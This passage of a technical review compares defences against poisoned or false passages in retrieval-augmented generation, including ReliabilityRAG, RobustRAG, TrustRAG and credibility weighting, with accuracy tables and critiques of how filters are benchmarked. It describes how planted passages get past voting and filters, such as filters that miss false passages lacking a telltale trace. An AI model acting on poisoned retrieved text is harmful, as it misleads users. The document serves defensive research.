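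Real search results leave voting defences little margin. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) collected Google results for three sets of questions and found the exact text of the answer in only 19% to 31% of the documents. Ten such documents would supply two or three correct votes on average, enough to withstand one replacement at most. Exact matching misses answers that are worded differently, so the true margin may be somewhat larger.

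The guarantee covers the leading answer whether it is right or wrong. If seven passages support a false answer and one supports the truth, the false answer would still lead after any two passages were replaced with gold ones. Counting votes cannot reveal that the majority is false, and the seven passages may all be copies of one text.

### Voting on written answers

Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text, because "86 billion" and "roughly 86,000 million neurons" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG, an earlier voting defence, counts keywords in the separate answers or combines next-word probabilities. Shen and colleagues point out that this discards much of the information in longer answers.

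ReliabilityRAG looks for contradictions between passages. The model first answers the question from each passage separately, and the system drops the passages for which it replied "I don't know". A smaller model then estimates the probability that each pair of remaining answers contradict each other, and a probability of 0.5 or more counts as a contradiction. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked passages if two sets are the same size. The language model writes the final answer from all the passages in that set together. If three passages give 86 billion neurons and two give 97 billion, the model uses only the three.

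If the contradiction test makes no mistakes, this method also fails when half the passages are false. Genuine passages all agree, so they form one consistent set. A false passage contradicts every genuine one, so any consistent set that includes it contains only false passages. The genuine set is therefore the largest as long as fewer than half of the passages are false.

Real contradiction tests make mistakes, and genuine passages may disagree because some are outdated. Shen and colleagues simulated a test that wrongly found contradictions in 5% of pairs of genuine passages and missed 20% or 40% of the contradictions between genuine and false passages. The chance of selecting a false passage stayed near zero when up to about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were false. The simulation treats errors as independent, but one badly worded passage could cause several errors.

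The next table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini (2024) with ten passages. In the rows with a false passage, one of the ten passages is false, so the misinformation ratio is 0.1. Few of the other passages contain the answer, so the false one probably makes up between a quarter and a third of the passages that give an answer, right or wrong.

| Questions and context | Plain RAG | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
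|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no false passage | 77% | 71% | 76% |
| RealtimeQA, false passage first | 45% | 67% | 70% |
| RealtimeQA, false passage last | 55% | 68% | 76% |
| Natural Questions, no false passage | 66.6% | 60.4% | 66.0% |
| Natural Questions, false passage first | 58.6% | 58.0% | 64.2% |
| Natural Questions, false passage last | 63.6% | 58.8% | 65.8% |

On RealtimeQA, RobustRAG lost 6 points when there were no false passages and gained 13 to 22 points when there was one. On Natural Questions, it scored below plain RAG in all three conditions. ReliabilityRAG lost at most one point when there were no false passages and outperformed plain RAG whenever there was one. It needs more computation, since ten passages require ten separate answers and up to 45 comparisons before the final answer.

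Shen and colleagues also tested a misinformation ratio of 0.4, with four of ten passages under attack. Mistral-7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52% with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG. The attacks were instructions to the model rather than false evidence. The researchers had first replaced every passage that lacked the answer with a reworded gold passage, so there were no distractors to shrink the margin.

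### Weighting by credibility

Giving credible passages more weight can defeat a false majority. By Bayes' rule, if a question has two possible answers and passages are independent, a passage that is right with probability p deserves a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

A source that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One gold passage from the first kind of source would therefore narrowly outweigh seven false passages from the second kind. If the reliability estimates are wrong, the same weights can make one false passage outweigh seven gold ones.

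CrAM, as Shen and colleagues describe it, uses an outside estimator to score each passage's credibility, then reduces the language model's attention to the text of low-scoring passages. The result depends on the estimator, which needs evidence beyond the passage's own claims. Dates and web addresses can provide some, but accuracy fell sharply when Hu and colleagues swapped the addresses of gold and adversarial pages.

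Shen and colleagues used search rank as a rough measure of credibility in a version of ReliabilityRAG for 50 passages. This version draws 20 samples of two passages each, and each passage is 10% less likely to enter a sample than the one ranked just above it. The model answers from each sample, and the method then looks for the largest consistent set of answers. Shen and colleagues tested it with one false passage among the 50, a misinformation ratio of 0.02. On RealtimeQA, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 77% without the false passage, 76% with it ranked last, and 64% with it ranked first. Plain RAG scored 71%, 61% and 45% in the same three conditions.

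The result for last place is good because a passage ranked there has only about a 2% chance of entering any of the 20 samples, so the model almost never reads it. The model would be just as unlikely to read a gold passage ranked there. Rank is a sensible guide if the search engine is good at placing unreliable pages low, but a retriever that scores only similarity may not do so.

### Training and stated confidence

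Training on noisy contexts is meant to change how the model itself uses passages. The hard-distractor training by Amiraz and colleagues, at noise ratios of 0.8 and 1, helped mainly at a ratio of 1. A model trained this way may not have learned to reject false passages.

Liu and colleagues trained models to state more accurate confidence. They measured the problem with expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

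ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number of answers. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for each of 100 answers and 50 are correct, its ECE is 0.4. The four open models in the study, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had average ECEs above 0.4 when given three passages from ordinary retrieval.

The controlled tests gave the models either one gold passage alone or one gold passage with two noise passages of the same kind, a noise ratio of 0.67. When both noise passages were false, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by an average of 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 35.1% for a distilled DeepSeek model, while the models' stated confidence hardly changed. Distractors made the models more confident, even when the distractors had nothing to do with the question. A user who relied on stated confidence would therefore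 get little warning of conflicting evidence and would be somewhat falsely reassured by irrelevant text.

NOVA fine-tunes a model on about 2,000 of its own responses, in which it judges each passage and then the group before giving an answer and a confidence level. The training mixtures include gold passages with false ones, gold passages with distractors, and groups with no useful passage. Liu and colleagues report that expected calibration error (ECE) improved by 10.9% on the kind of questions used in training and 8.0% on others. If the error started at 0.4, an improvement of that size would still leave it above 0.25, a level the paper calls unsatisfactory.

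The training rules are also debatable. One requires the model to answer as it would without retrieval when false passages are present. This protects answers the model already knows, but it also discards the gold passage, which the model needs when its own answer is wrong or outdated. The rule is also not triggered when all the passages support the same false answer, because they don't conflict. Better-calibrated confidence is still useful, because a system can abstain or ask for a human check when confidence is low.

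### Answers that defences lose or spoil

Two critiques from October 2026 question how researchers measure defences. Dahal and Xiong (2026) argue in *Prevented is Not Protected* that counting the attacks a defence stops can hide the errors it causes. They ran each question with clean passages and with poisoned ones, with and without a defence, and compared the four answers. Their main tests used Llama-3-8B, five retrieved passages, and 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

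The study adapted three defences. KeywordAgg is the keyword version of RobustRAG. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages, then compares the rest with the model's own knowledge. The third defence is an instruction telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence. The table shows how many of 100 answers endorsed the planted claim, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Questions and planted passages | No defence | KeywordAgg | Cautious instruction | TrustRAG |
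|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one per question | 35 | 34 | 61 | 11 |
| HotpotQA, five per question | 77 | 58 | 76 | 9 |
| Natural Questions, one per question | 42 | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Natural Questions, five per question | 59 | 47 | 65 | 2 |

With one planted passage, the cautious instruction made the model endorse the false claim more often. TrustRAG did best in every row, but its advantage doesn't show when answers are scored by searching for the planted text. When Dahal and Xiong scored HotpotQA answers this way, TrustRAG seemed to prevent 20 false answers and introduce 20 new ones. They read all 40 pairs and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the answer mentioned the planted claim but questioned or rejected it.

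The loss of accuracy on clean passages is much less certain. Dahal and Xiong ran another 200 clean questions from each dataset and checked which correct answers stayed correct under each defence. On Natural Questions, the model had 92 correct answers without a defence. KeywordAgg lost 17 of these and kept 56, and the judge could not decide on the other 19, so the loss was between 18% and 39%. TrustRAG lost 4 and kept 23, with 65 undecided, so its loss was between 4% and 75%. Even these ranges assume that the judge's definite verdicts were right, but when it gave a definite verdict on correctness, it agreed with human reviewers in only 50 of 68 cases. Dahal and Xiong rightly call the question unresolved. TrustRAG's low adoption rate may be partly due to vague answers, which would make it less useful than the table suggests.

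They also tested detectors that make the system abstain when the passages' retrieval scores form an unusual pattern. They set the threshold so that about 1% of clean contexts would trigger a false alarm. On HotpotQA, a detector based on gaps between scores caught 59 of 60 answers containing the planted text with one planted passage per question, but none of 96 with five. A single planted passage stood out from the genuine ones, but when all five passages were planted, there were no genuine ones to compare them with.

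### Benchmark shortcuts and thresholds

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examine filters that score each retrieved passage for signs of poisoning. They argue that many of these filters detect how a benchmark's false passages were made rather than anything about their claims. In one published evaluation, the false passages were so much longer than the genuine ones that word count alone separated them almost perfectly. Of the 21 evaluations they surveyed, 8 verifiably used passages containing one particular trace of the software that produced them, and 5 used passages with unusual length or repetition.

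One of the filters they tested, RAGuard, missed 19% of the false passages in the standard test. It missed 76% when the passages lacked the software's trace, although the false claims were unchanged. This filter is unrelated to Zeng and colleagues' RAGuard benchmark of political claims, and another defence also has the same name.

A filter ranks passages by how suspicious they seem and rejects those above a threshold. AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a random false passage scores higher than a random genuine one. Suppose false passages score 0.9, genuine ones score 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. If false passages in another collection score 0.4 and genuine ones still score 0.1, the ranking is still perfect, but the filter rejects none of the false passages.

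Something similar happened to a filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves. On a changed set of medical passages, its AUROC was still 0.953, but at its original threshold it missed 98.6% of the false passages. With a new threshold that rejected 5% of genuine passages, it missed 32.1%. An operator could set that threshold from the scores of genuine passages alone, but would need labelled false passages to measure how many the filter still missed. The evidence covers four collections. The researchers' measure of benchmark shortcuts gave the wrong direction in 40 of 90 individual comparisons, so it cannot predict how a particular filter will perform.

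Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how many genuine passages the filter rejected at the threshold it used. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's first stage rejected 24% of genuine passages, and a contradiction filter based on ReliabilityRAG rejected 42%. These rejections do more harm when there are few gold passages. If rejections were independent, the contradiction filter would remove a single gold passage 42% of the time, but if there were three, it would remove them all about 7% of the time.

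The share of false passages among those retrieved also affects how many of the rejected passages are really false. The adjusted medical filter catches 68% of false passages and rejects 5% of genuine ones. If a fifth of the retrieved passages are false, about 77% of the passages it rejects are false. If one in a thousand is false, that share falls to about 1%.
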